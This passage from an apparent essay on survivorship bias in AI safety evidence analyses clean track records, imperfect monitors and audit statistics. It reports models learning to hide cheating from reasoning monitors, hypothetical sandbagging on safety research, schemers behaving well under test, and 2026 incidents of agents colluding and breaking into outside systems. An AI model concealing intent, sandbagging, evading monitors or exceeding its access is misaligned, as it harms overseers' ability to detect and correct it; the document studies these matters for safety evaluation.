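The change also made the model's reasoning a less reliable test. A monitor that flagged a shortcut whenever the model mentioned it would have caught 89% of shortcuts at the start of the run and 64% at the end. Training had therefore not made the test worthless, as it would in the extreme case where every misaligned model learns to pass. But anyone who measured the monitor's sensitivity at the start and assumed it stayed the same would have expected it to miss 11% of shortcuts at the end, when it would have missed 36%.

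In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google (2025) recommended monitoring models during training but warned that using the monitor as a training signal could teach a model to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately produced this effect in 2025 by penalizing a model for revealing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat.

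Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. But each condition had only one run, so some of the difference could come from chance, as the hundred copies of BERT illustrate. OpenAI's result makes chance a less likely explanation for the direction of the effect, but not for its size.

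The size of this effect matters for Anthropic because it accidentally exposed some of Mythos Preview's reasoning to its reward programs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that this significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. Google's run suggests the direction of the error's effect, but the exposure was different and the rewards may have been too. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to train pairs of models that differed only in whether the reward programs received the reasoning, use several seeds for each, and report every pair.

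## Safety track records

Once a model is in use, nobody knows how many flaws it has. People have only its track record, which is the number of tasks it has done and the failures someone noticed.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose first that nobody misses or hides a failure. A model does $n$ independent tasks, each with the same unknown probability $p$ of harm, and none causes harm. The chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 tasks without harm, the limit is about 3 in 10,000.

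The 95% limit means that any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the true rate is below the limit. To get a probability for the rate itself, we need a prior judgement. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely will arrive at almost the same limit, but should expect only about a 50% chance that the next 10,000 tasks will all be free of failures. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about safety-critical software in 1993.

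Clean records are even less useful for telling one low rate from another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. Suppose a company claims to have halved a model's harm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. All 520 trials would be clean 59% of the time at the old rate and 77% of the time at the new one, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. After a clean test, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower their estimated probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%.

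| True harm rate | Chance that 520 trials are all clean | Clean trials needed to favour half that rate by 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

According to Kaur, 520 clean trials are still strong evidence against harms as common as 1 in 100. For harms rarer than about 1 in 750, a single failure shifts the odds more than a clean result does. The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Someone who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a clean record that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about 92,000 trials.

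These figures assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many variations on one prompt. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a protection system for a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In the extreme case, a schemer recognizes tests and always behaves well in them, so 10,000 trials provide little more evidence than one.

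A clean record also puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for situations like those in the record. Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with about 9,000 requests from real users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers type, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

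### Failures that nobody notices

If people notice only a share $d$ of the failures, then after $n$ tasks with no noticed failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/(nd)$. For 10,000 such tasks, the limit is about 3 in 10,000 if people notice every failure, 3 in 1,000 if they notice one in ten, and 3 in 100 if they notice one in a hundred.

Dividing by $d$ requires knowing its value. Evaluators can estimate it by planting flaws, but the estimate only applies to failures that resemble the planted ones. If monitoring never catches a certain kind of failure, $d$ is zero for that kind, and no number of clean tasks can put an upper limit on how often it happens.

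People discover some failures late. Insurers set money aside for claims "incurred but not reported" because some recent accidents are not yet in their files. A larger share of failures is missing from the record when a system's use is growing. Suppose people always notice a failure exactly two months after it happens, and the number of tasks doubles every month. About three-quarters of all tasks took place in the last two months, so a record of 10,000 tasks with no known failures is evidence about only the first 2,500 or so.

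Even when people notice failures, they may log them in too little detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a driverless car that can either brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. A log might list four failures in 50,000 decisions without distinguishing the two kinds. Salako and Muhammad show that such a log can support dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously.

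They also point out that if the car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. An AI company that blocks a suspicious command has the same problem, since it never sees what the command would have done.

### Software that is "proven in use"

Engineers had to decide how far to trust a clean record long before AI models were in wide use. Some safety standards accept "proven in use" arguments, which rely on how a product has performed in service. Schäbe and Braband (2015) write in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that engineers need such arguments when they want to use an existing product in an environment it was not designed for. The service record therefore comes from different conditions than those in which the product will be used.

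A clean record is most persuasive when there are other reasons to trust the product, and conservative Bayesian inference can include these reasons without overstating them. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify that much detail, and when the record contains few or no failures, the conclusion may depend heavily on details they cannot justify. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask assessors only for a limited claim, such as 50% confidence that the system meets its engineering target. They then use the prior consistent with that claim that gives the most pessimistic answer.

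Let $\theta$ be the initial confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target $\varepsilon$, and suppose we want to claim that it is no higher than a less demanding limit $p$. In the worst case, a system that meets the target only just meets it, and a system that misses it has a failure rate barely above $p$, where it is hardest to catch. After $n$ clean tasks, the confidence in the claim is then at least

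$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The formula for the survivor rate also applies here, with the clean record as the test. Suppose the target is 1 failure in 100,000 tasks and the claim is that the system fails no more than once in 1,000. After 3,000 clean tasks, an assessor who started with 50% confidence that the system meets the target can have 95% confidence in the claim. An assessor who started with 10% can have only 68%, and would need about 5,200 clean tasks to reach 95%.

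Survivorship bias can enter through $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that had no known safety faults after long use. This survivor rate will be too high if people missed faults in the earlier systems.

### When the system changes

Developers often update a system while its record is still growing. After fixing the fault behind a failure, they may start counting again from zero, or they may keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and David Wright, who found that keeping the record is more conservative, even though restarting gives the system no credit for its earlier successes.

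Suppose we want 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and we start by treating every rate as equally likely. This takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure. If the system fails on its 500th task, discarding the record and starting again would require about 3,000 more tasks, all without a failure. Keeping the record would require about 4,200 more, for a total of about 4,700 with only one failure. In this example, starting again is the stricter rule only if the failure comes after about the 1,750th task.

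For a large update, such as a thoroughly retrained component, Zhao and colleagues treat the old and new failure rates as two unknowns and ask what the assessor knows about their relationship. An assessor might be 95% confident in the old version and, after seeing the old version's record, 90% confident that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% doubts add up, leaving 85% confidence in the new version. After five such updates with no new evidence, confidence could fall to 45%.

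Driverless cars show how common this problem is. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues modelled how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's cars, using 51 months of public road tests during which the company kept updating the software. In their 2020 paper, they argue that the trend is useful for planning but that nobody should base a safety claim on extrapolating it.

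### The continuity argument

A new AI model usually differs from the previous one much more than a software program differs from its last version after a patch. Developers still rely on the track records of earlier models, as Anthropic did in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic argued that its earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, could not have reliably hidden coherent misaligned goals across a large volume of use. If any of them had pursued such goals, Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs after release, and it had seen none. It concluded that its development process tends to produce models without dangerous coherent goals, at least when the models are broadly similar to past ones. Since the parts of development that matter most for alignment had not changed much, it took this as some evidence that Mythos Preview also lacked such goals.

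This argument is sound in structure because the models with track records and the models being predicted come from the same process, including the audits before release. But each model counts as only one trial of that process, however many conversations it has had. If ten models have clean records and each was an independent product of the process, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of misaligned models is 26%. If only half of misaligned models would have shown warning signs, the limit is 52%.

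The argument also depends on misaligned models being bad at hiding. If 90% of them would reveal themselves, a clean record multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 10. At 50% it doubles the odds, and at 10% it raises them by only a ninth. As models get better at concealment, each new clean record is weaker evidence of alignment.

Anthropic acknowledged several of these limits. It gave the argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases. It could not rule out that someone had corrupted the training data. A model might also do nothing noticeable for many months after release to avoid being caught. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that models no more capable than Opus 4.6 had done this, because it would have expected to see some less successful attempts first.

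That reply assumes that Anthropic would have noticed the less successful attempts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the argument again, as one of four lines of evidence that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across most situations. The report lists among its limitations that models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

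METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the August report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

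If the report's conclusion would have been much the same at a higher level of risk, it is weak evidence that the risk is low. Limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm today, but we can infer little from it about what the models would do with more capability. It also makes the earlier clean records less impressive, because a model that could not cause a catastrophe would not have caused one, whatever its goals.

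METR called its review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR says nothing was redacted and no conclusions changed.

### What the 2026 incidents show about detection

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. An agent here is a copy of a model that carries out a long task by itself. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

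X-Risk Daily's newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the break-in took OpenAI by surprise. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May and the company's first public account of them to the end of July. If these dates are right, the public record of OpenAI's agents was misleadingly clean for about two months.

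Anthropic's first count of security incidents involving its models was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and in July disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

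The January case had therefore already happened when Anthropic wrote in April that its earlier models, including Opus 4.6, had shown no warning signs of dangerous goals. The case doesn't refute that claim, which concerned behaviour after release and coherent hidden goals. The model was an early version taking a test, and Anthropic had told it that the systems were simulated. But when Anthropic made the claim, it didn't know about a serious incident already in its own files.

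Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four cases but no others as serious. Finding all four is some evidence that the search works, since a search that caught half of such cases would find all four only 6% of the time. But people had already found these four by other means, so they may be easier to find than any that remain. All four also came from evaluations that the same outside company built, with the same kind of mistake in the set-up.

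Outsiders are sometimes better placed to notice a failure, but they may not recognize it as one. Suppose a model with internet access sends a false tip to a police website. If the website marks the tip as spam, the police have little reason to investigate where it came from. The developer might then learn of it only months later, if someone searches its logs.

Failures that look like ordinary poor work may be the hardest to notice. For example, a model that secretly puts less effort into safety research might complete 10% of a set of coding tasks when its developer describes the work as safety research, and 16% when the developer describes similar work as research to make models more capable.

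The model fails most of these items either way, so a reader of any one transcript could easily take the failure for an honest one. The pattern shows up only in a comparison of the two groups. If the items are independent, the developer needs about 490 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. A developer that doesn't make the comparison would have no failures of this kind in its records.

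### Why incident counts are not rates

Reporting can also make models look worse than they are. Companies and journalists publish failures, but few people write about an agent that finished its work without incident. Someone who learns about AI models mainly from incident reports will see a sample selected for bad behaviour, the reverse of survivorship bias.

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of tasks as well as the number of incidents. Suppose a company reports 4 serious incidents one year and 12 the next, while the number of tasks its models perform grows from 10 million to 100 million. Incidents have tripled, but the rate has fallen from 0.4 to 0.12 per million tasks. The tasks counted must also be ones in which the incident could have happened. Dividing Anthropic's 4 cases by 481 million transcripts would be misleading, because in most of those transcripts the model probably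 had no way to reach the internet.

Deciding what counts as one incident is also hard. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one failure or about 700. Agents that exchanged messages and joined a shared plan did not fail independently, so counting 700 would greatly overstate how much evidence the attack provides about the chance of another one.

Comparing companies adds another problem, because a company that searches harder for incidents will find more of them. If two companies each have 50 serious incidents in 100 million tasks, but the first finds 40 of them and the second finds 5, the second will look eight times as safe. Readers who punish a company for the number of incidents it finds therefore give other companies a reason to search less.

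Some measurements do report failures as a share of all cases. *the perilous state of frontier ai* cites OpenAI research from June 2026 that used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how a model would behave after release. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. This method avoids the bias toward dramatic incidents, but it could not measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it can count only behaviour that someone recognizes as bad.

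Published measurements of this kind are far from standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

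### Records that a catastrophe would have erased

The record would also omit any catastrophe that had killed everyone, because nobody would be here to list it. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap the "anthropic shadow". "Anthropic" here refers to human observers, not the company.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, 200 of which suffer a huge asteroid impact. Half of these impacts kill everyone on the planet. Of the 900 planets that still have inhabitants, 100 have had an impact, so the survivors find one in 11% of their histories, although the true rate is 20%. If an impact has probability $P$ and kills everyone with probability $Q$, the share of surviving planets with an impact in their past is

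$$\frac{P(1-Q)}{1-PQ}$$

The gap grows as impacts become deadlier. If every impact is fatal, survivors find none in their past, whatever the true rate. Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that people who estimate the risk of such events from the Earth's history will tend to underestimate it. Cannell similarly treated our survival as biased evidence about whether intelligence usually leads to extinction.

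The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that we could not have found a catastrophe in our past that killed everyone, but denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record. The basic objection is that our survival is itself evidence, because a dangerous planet is less likely than a safe one to have living inhabitants. Anyone who takes survival for granted ignores this evidence.

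Suppose we think it equally likely that total catastrophes have struck 10% or 90% of planets like ours by now. None has struck the Earth, which is nine times as likely if the rate is 10%, so an astronaut watching from a safe distance would put the chance of the lower rate at 90%. We have the same information about the Earth as the astronaut. It would be odd if we had to reach a different answer only because a catastrophe would have killed us.

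The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with a story about a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have noticed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect they missed on purpose.

A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that the universe may contain so many planets that some would have survivors even if the risk is high. Every survivor would then see a history without catastrophe. This reply depends on how we treat the fact that we are among the survivors.

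| How we reason | Probability that the risk is low |
|---|---|
| This particular planet survived | 90% |
| We are a random sample from all observers, before and after the catastrophes | 84% |
| We are a random sample from the survivors only | 50% |

The second row assumes that every planet has the same number of observers before the date of the possible catastrophe, and the same number again afterwards if it survives. A clean history is worthless as evidence only in the last row. Our position in that row is like that of outsiders who are always shown a model that passed, after an unknown number of attempts by the developer. That fairly describes released models, because developers use tests to choose what to release. Critics of the anthropic shadow can reply that nobody searched through planets for a survivor and then put us on it.

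In 2023 Christopher King raised another objection, arguing that reasoning with the anthropic shadow conflicts with the plans a person would have made beforehand. Suppose that before the danger begins, people decide how much their descendants should spend on shelters if everyone is still alive a thousand years later. The plan will take effect nine times as often if the risk is low, so they should plan as though low risk will then be 90% likely. If the descendants follow the last row of the table instead, they will want to abandon the plan, even though it was sensible when their ancestors made it and nothing unforeseen has happened since.

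These objections make the anthropic shadow a doubtful reason to discard a clean history. They are less decisive for someone who thinks the universe contains many similar observers and that we should reason as if we were picked at random from a narrow group of them, because philosophers still disagree about how to choose that group.

### What depends on the anthropic shadow

Whether our survival counts as evidence matters most where the history is long. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, so without an anthropic shadow the rule of three limits the natural risk of extinction to about 1 in 67,000 a year. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used similar reasoning in 2019 to conclude that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. If our survival isn't evidence about the risk, we lose these limits and have to rely on other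 evidence. For asteroids, that could include craters on the Moon, where an impact would have killed nobody.

For AI the choice matters much less, because the history is so short. Suppose, generously, that AI models have been capable of causing a catastrophe that would kill everyone for five years. Five years without one would put the 95% upper limit on the annual risk at about 45%, even with no anthropic shadow. If the models have been that capable for only a year, the limit is 95%. Because the models change every year, even these limits are less applicable to future years than to past ones.

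Smaller incidents are more informative because people survive to record them. Both sides of the dispute can use the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. But inferring the risk of a catastrophe from such incidents requires an estimate of how often they would grow into one, and no one has made that estimate yet.

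## What a corrected estimate of alignment success requires

Even an exact survivor rate is compatible with almost any base rate, depending on how well the filters before release screen out misaligned candidates. Suppose an outsider knew that exactly 90% of released models are aligned, which no track record could show. If aligned and misaligned candidates are equally likely to pass the filters, the base rate is also 90%. If aligned candidates are 9 times as likely to pass, the base rate is 50%, and if they are 891 times as likely, it is 1%.

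Statisticians call this an identification problem. According to *Partial identification and missing data* (2017), a chapter of university lecture notes, a quantity is identified if arbitrarily large samples could in principle reveal it. Even an unlimited number of released models would not reveal the base rate, so an estimate needs other kinds of information.

### What an estimate has to include

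Estimating a success rate requires first deciding what counts as success and under which conditions. Suppose 12 of 20 versions do what the developer intended in supervised coding sessions, but only 3 of those 12 still do so when they work alone for a week. The success rate is 60% if success means behaving as intended in the supervised sessions, and 15% if it also means doing so when working alone.

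The count then has to cover every attempt, including runs the developer abandoned before any formal test. If the developer also stopped 10 runs early because they looked bad, and none would have succeeded, the 60% falls to 40%.

We also need to know the filter's rule for choosing which versions to keep, because different rules keep different versions. One developer might reject any version that fails any of five tests, another might release the highest scorer, and a third might override the tests when a deadline is close. We also need each test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, which researchers usually measure on models with planted flaws.

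Attempts that share data or a starting point tend to succeed or fail together, so we have to know how much they depend on one another. To predict whether alignment will succeed in the next model, we also have to know whether that model will face the same filter.

### Twenty training runs

Suppose a developer trains 20 models and tests each one. The test flags 14 and passes 6. Its false-alarm rate is 10% and its sensitivity is 80%.

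If none of the models were misaligned, the test would flag about 10% of them. If all were, it would flag about 80%. The actual share, 70%, is six-sevenths of the way from 10% to 80%, so about 86% of the models were misaligned. Rogan and Gladen published the general formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\text{misaligned share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

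By this estimate, about 17 of the 20 models were misaligned. The test misses a fifth of misaligned models, or 3.4 of the 17, so about 57% of the 6 models that passed are misaligned.

The table compares this with a sensitivity of 95%. The ranges account for chance variation in how many of the 20 models the test flagged.

| | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, of all models | 86% | 71% |
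| 95% range | 51% to 100% | 42% to 92% |
| Misaligned, of models that pass | 57% | 12% |
| 95% range | 19% to 100% | 4% to 39% |

The 14 flags and 6 survivors are the same in both columns. The test's sensitivity has a moderate effect on the estimate for all models but a very large effect on the estimate for the survivors, because the misaligned survivors are exactly the models the test missed.

The ranges come from applying the formula to an exact interval for the flagged share, 46% to 88%. Rogan and Gladen's original interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, and with a sensitivity of 80% it would run from 57% to an impossible 114%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that their interval is known to perform poorly.

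Even these ranges are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the test's error rates were known exactly. If the developer estimated the sensitivity from catching 8 of 10 planted flaws, and the false-alarm rate from wrongly flagging 1 of 10 harmless models, the standard error of the 86% estimate rises from about 15 to 21 percentage points. The ten planted flaws add slightly more uncertainty than the 20 training runs.

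Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, corrected the results of a rapid HIV test that 225 pregnant participants took in an East African survey. The test was positive for 5.3% of them, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of the variance came from the study that measured the test's accuracy, because it included only 32 people without HIV.

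The range widens further if the outcomes of the 20 runs are correlated, perhaps because all the runs started from the same pretrained model. At a correlation of 0.3, the 20 runs provide about as much information as 3 independent runs, and the standard error of the 86% would be about 38 points even if the error rates were known. The correlation matters less if the estimate only needs to cover further runs from that same pretrained model.

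### When the test's error rates change

Suppose the developer keeps using this test for a year and favours training methods whose models tend to pass. The test flags only 8 of the next 20 models. With the original sensitivity of 80%, the formula gives a misaligned share of 43%, half of what it was. But if the sensitivity has fallen to 45%, the misaligned share is still 86%, and about 79% of the models that pass are misaligned, compared with 57% a year earlier.

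Both histories produce the same number of flags, so the developer has to remeasure sensitivity for each generation of models, using planted flaws that those models could plausibly have.

People who use AI models to grade other AI models have the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to these graders, using a calibration set of answers whose correct labels are known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing one calibration for several models assumes the grader errs at the same rates on all of them. Graders of alignment are harder to calibrate than ordinary graders because nobody has correct labels for a model's goals.

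The correction also becomes unstable as the test's sensitivity approaches its false-alarm rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. When the two are equal, the test flags aligned and misaligned models at the same rate, so its results give no information about how many of each there are.

The formula also can't recover the true failure rate when a test flags nothing, because there are no positive results to reweight. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case, in which an automated judge flagged none of the transcripts in a batch from AI agents handling transactions.

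The formula sometimes gives an impossible result. Edwards and colleagues point out that such results can reveal mistaken assumptions about a test. For example, if the sensitivity were 60%, the 14 flags in the first batch would imply that 120% of the models were misaligned. With only 20 models, though, this could also happen by chance. If every model were misaligned and the sensitivity were 60%, the test would flag 14 or more of them 25% of the time.

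### Runs with no test result

The formula needs a test result for every run. When some runs have none, researchers can use several other methods, each of which makes up for the missing results with an assumption.

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman studied how to estimate what women could earn when wages are observable only for those with jobs. His method first predicts who works, then uses that prediction to correct the wage estimate. If unmeasured things that make a woman more likely to work also tend to raise her wage, workers' average wage will overstate what women without jobs could earn. Heckman could calculate the size of the overstatement by assuming that the unmeasured influences on work and on wages follow a joint bell curve. The method works best when the data include something that affects whether a woman works but not what employers would offer her, such as the number of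 children she has.

An outsider who sees only released models can't take the first step, because predicting which versions survive requires some information about those that didn't. Olley and Pakes could correct for closed factories because they had records of them. A developer has records of its rejected versions, but it would also need something that affects whether a version survives and has no effect on that version's goals. A launch deadline can affect survival by leading a developer to release a version it would otherwise have rejected, but it may also affect the version's goals by cutting short the alignment training. The bell curve is also an assumption about versions that nobody measured.

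Inverse-probability weighting instead assumes that the investigated models are representative of all models trained with the same method. Suppose a developer trains 10 models with each of two methods, A and B, and can determine whether a model is aligned through a long and expensive investigation. It investigates 5 of the A models and finds 4 aligned, and investigates 2 of the B models and finds 1 aligned. Among the 7 investigated models, 71% are aligned, but A models are over-represented. Counting each investigated A model as 2 models and each investigated B model as 5 gives an estimate of 13 aligned models in 20, or 65%.

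This weighted estimate is correct on average if the developer randomly chose which models to investigate within each method. If the developer investigated only models that had behaved well, the weights would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

Suppose the developer also trained 10 models with a method C and discarded all of them without an investigation. No weight can make an A or B model represent a C model. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, which concerns clinical trials, explains that a larger sample doesn't solve this problem when some kinds of case are certain to go unobserved. The developer could investigate a thousand more A and B models and learn nothing about C. Since audits are meant to remove whole kinds of model, this problem will be common.

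The economist Charles Manski's approach is to calculate the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows instead of a single figure. In the example with methods A, B and C, the estimate for all 30 models is 43% if every C model was misaligned and 77% if every one was aligned. If a developer knows of 6 successes in 20 attempts and nothing about the other 14, the success rate is between 30% and 100%.

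These bounds assume nothing about the missing cases, but they assume that the 6 successes are real. If investigators can say only that between 40% and 90% of the versions that passed are aligned, the range widens to between 12% and 97%.

A modest assumption can narrow the range of possible success rates. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) estimated the share of people in Illinois who had been infected by early April 2020, when the state had tested only about 0.5% of its population. With no assumption about untested people, the possible range was more than 99 percentage points wide. Most people then needed symptoms or a known contact to get a test, so they assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested ones. With this assumption, and allowing for infections the tests missed, they put the infection rate between 0.1% and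 51.7%.

For AI models, the corresponding assumption is that rejected versions are aligned no more often than versions that passed. In the example, this lowers the upper bound from 97% to 90%. The assumption is usually reasonable, but it would fail for a test that is harder for honest models to pass than for deceptive ones. Manski and Molinari argue that a wide range based on believable assumptions is more informative than a precise figure based on doubtful ones. For alignment, that range may be so wide that it is mainly useful for showing which missing information is most worth collecting.

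### Counting failures with two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Inspectors can count defects in a similar way. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the version with two inspectors, which uses the number of defects that only one of them found, the number that only the other found, and the number that both found. If the inspectors work independently and every defect is equally easy to find, the estimated number that both missed is

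$$\frac{\text{found only by A}\times\text{found only by B}}{\text{found by both}}$$

Comparing two AI audits is appealing because it doesn't require knowing in advance which models are flawed. The overlap between their findings would provide an estimate of each audit's sensitivity and of the number of flawed models both missed.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) illustrates what can go wrong by describing an earlier study of 51 compounds that a drug company had abandoned because they were toxic to the liver. Researchers ran two laboratory tests on each compound. Both tests detected 18 compounds, one test alone detected 5, the other alone detected 15, and neither detected the remaining 13.

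Someone who didn't know the total would estimate that the tests had missed $5\times15/18$, or about 4 compounds, for a total of 42. If all 51 compounds were toxic, the tests had missed 13. Some compounds were evidently hard for both tests to detect, so the tests tended to miss the same ones. These shared misses also make each test look more sensitive than it was when it is judged only on the compounds the other detected. One test caught 18 of the 23 compounds that the other detected, or 78%, but only 33 of the full 51, or 65%.

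Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tried the method on logs of AI agents' actions. He replayed recorded sessions of agents using software tools while shutting down and restarting the components that carry the logs. A separate ledger kept the true number of actions. In the main condition, the two logs lost records in the same outages. The 95% interval estimated from those two logs alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. On average, the estimate was 54 actions too low in runs of about 316 to 353 actions.

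The estimate improved greatly when Theodoro added a different kind of record, the final state of the system the agents had worked on. This record misses actions that were later undone, but outages don't affect it. The interval then contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs.

The method can also fail without warning. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. When that extra loss reached a fifth, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, even though it was barely wider than before.

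Two automated audits that rely on similar AI models may miss the same flaws, just as the two logs that go down together miss the same events. An audit before release and a search of the model's later work are more likely to miss different flaws. But the method can only count flaws that at least one detector has some chance of finding. A scheming model that behaves well whenever anyone could be checking would be missing from both lists, so the estimate would leave it out.

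### Correcting the winner's score

When a developer releases the best-scoring version, the correction has to allow for the luck that helped it win. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) develops estimates and confidence intervals for this situation. Its methods take the selection rule as given and use the estimates for every option, including the losers. The correction is small when the winning score is far ahead of the rest, because luck is unlikely to have decided the result, and larger when the lead is narrow.

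Their main example is a job-training programme for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites. The programme had small effects on earnings at 12 of them, but trainees in San Jose earned over \$6,500 more than a control group over two years. The government tried to reproduce that success at 12 new sites, where trainees earned \$1,135 less than the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

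Luck alone could not explain the disappointment. When Andrews and colleagues corrected the San Jose result for selection, it hardly changed, even though the usual estimate for the winning site was too high in about 85% of simulations based on the original data. The San Jose centre's connections with local employers may have been part of the difference.

To use these methods, an auditor would need the scores of all the candidate versions, their margins of error and the rule for choosing among them. Developers often publish only the winner's score and may choose by weighing many results informally, which leaves no exact rule to correct for. Neither these methods nor scoring the winner on fresh items can fix a test that measures the wrong thing, because both correct only for luck.

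A simpler way to avoid the bias is to choose a version using half of the test items and score it on the other half, but the choice then depends on less data. In the job-training simulations, choosing a site this way lowered the average benefit at the chosen site by more than 25%. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker cares more about picking the best option or measuring it accurately.

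### When the filter changes

Users who will only ever see systems that passed the same filter can mostly ignore the failures it removes. Those failures start to matter when the filter changes.

Dunn and Beltran describe this problem in drug discovery. Computer models that predict toxicity learn from the test results of earlier compounds. Chemists often avoided making and testing structures they thought dangerous, so those compounds have little or no test data. Generative AI can now propose similar compounds, and a company may rely on these models to judge them.

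In a hypothetical example, 8% of the compounds that chemists originally proposed belonged to a class suspected of forming harmful by-products in the body, but only 1% of the compounds that reached full testing did. Of the compounds that a new AI generator proposes, 15% belong to this class.

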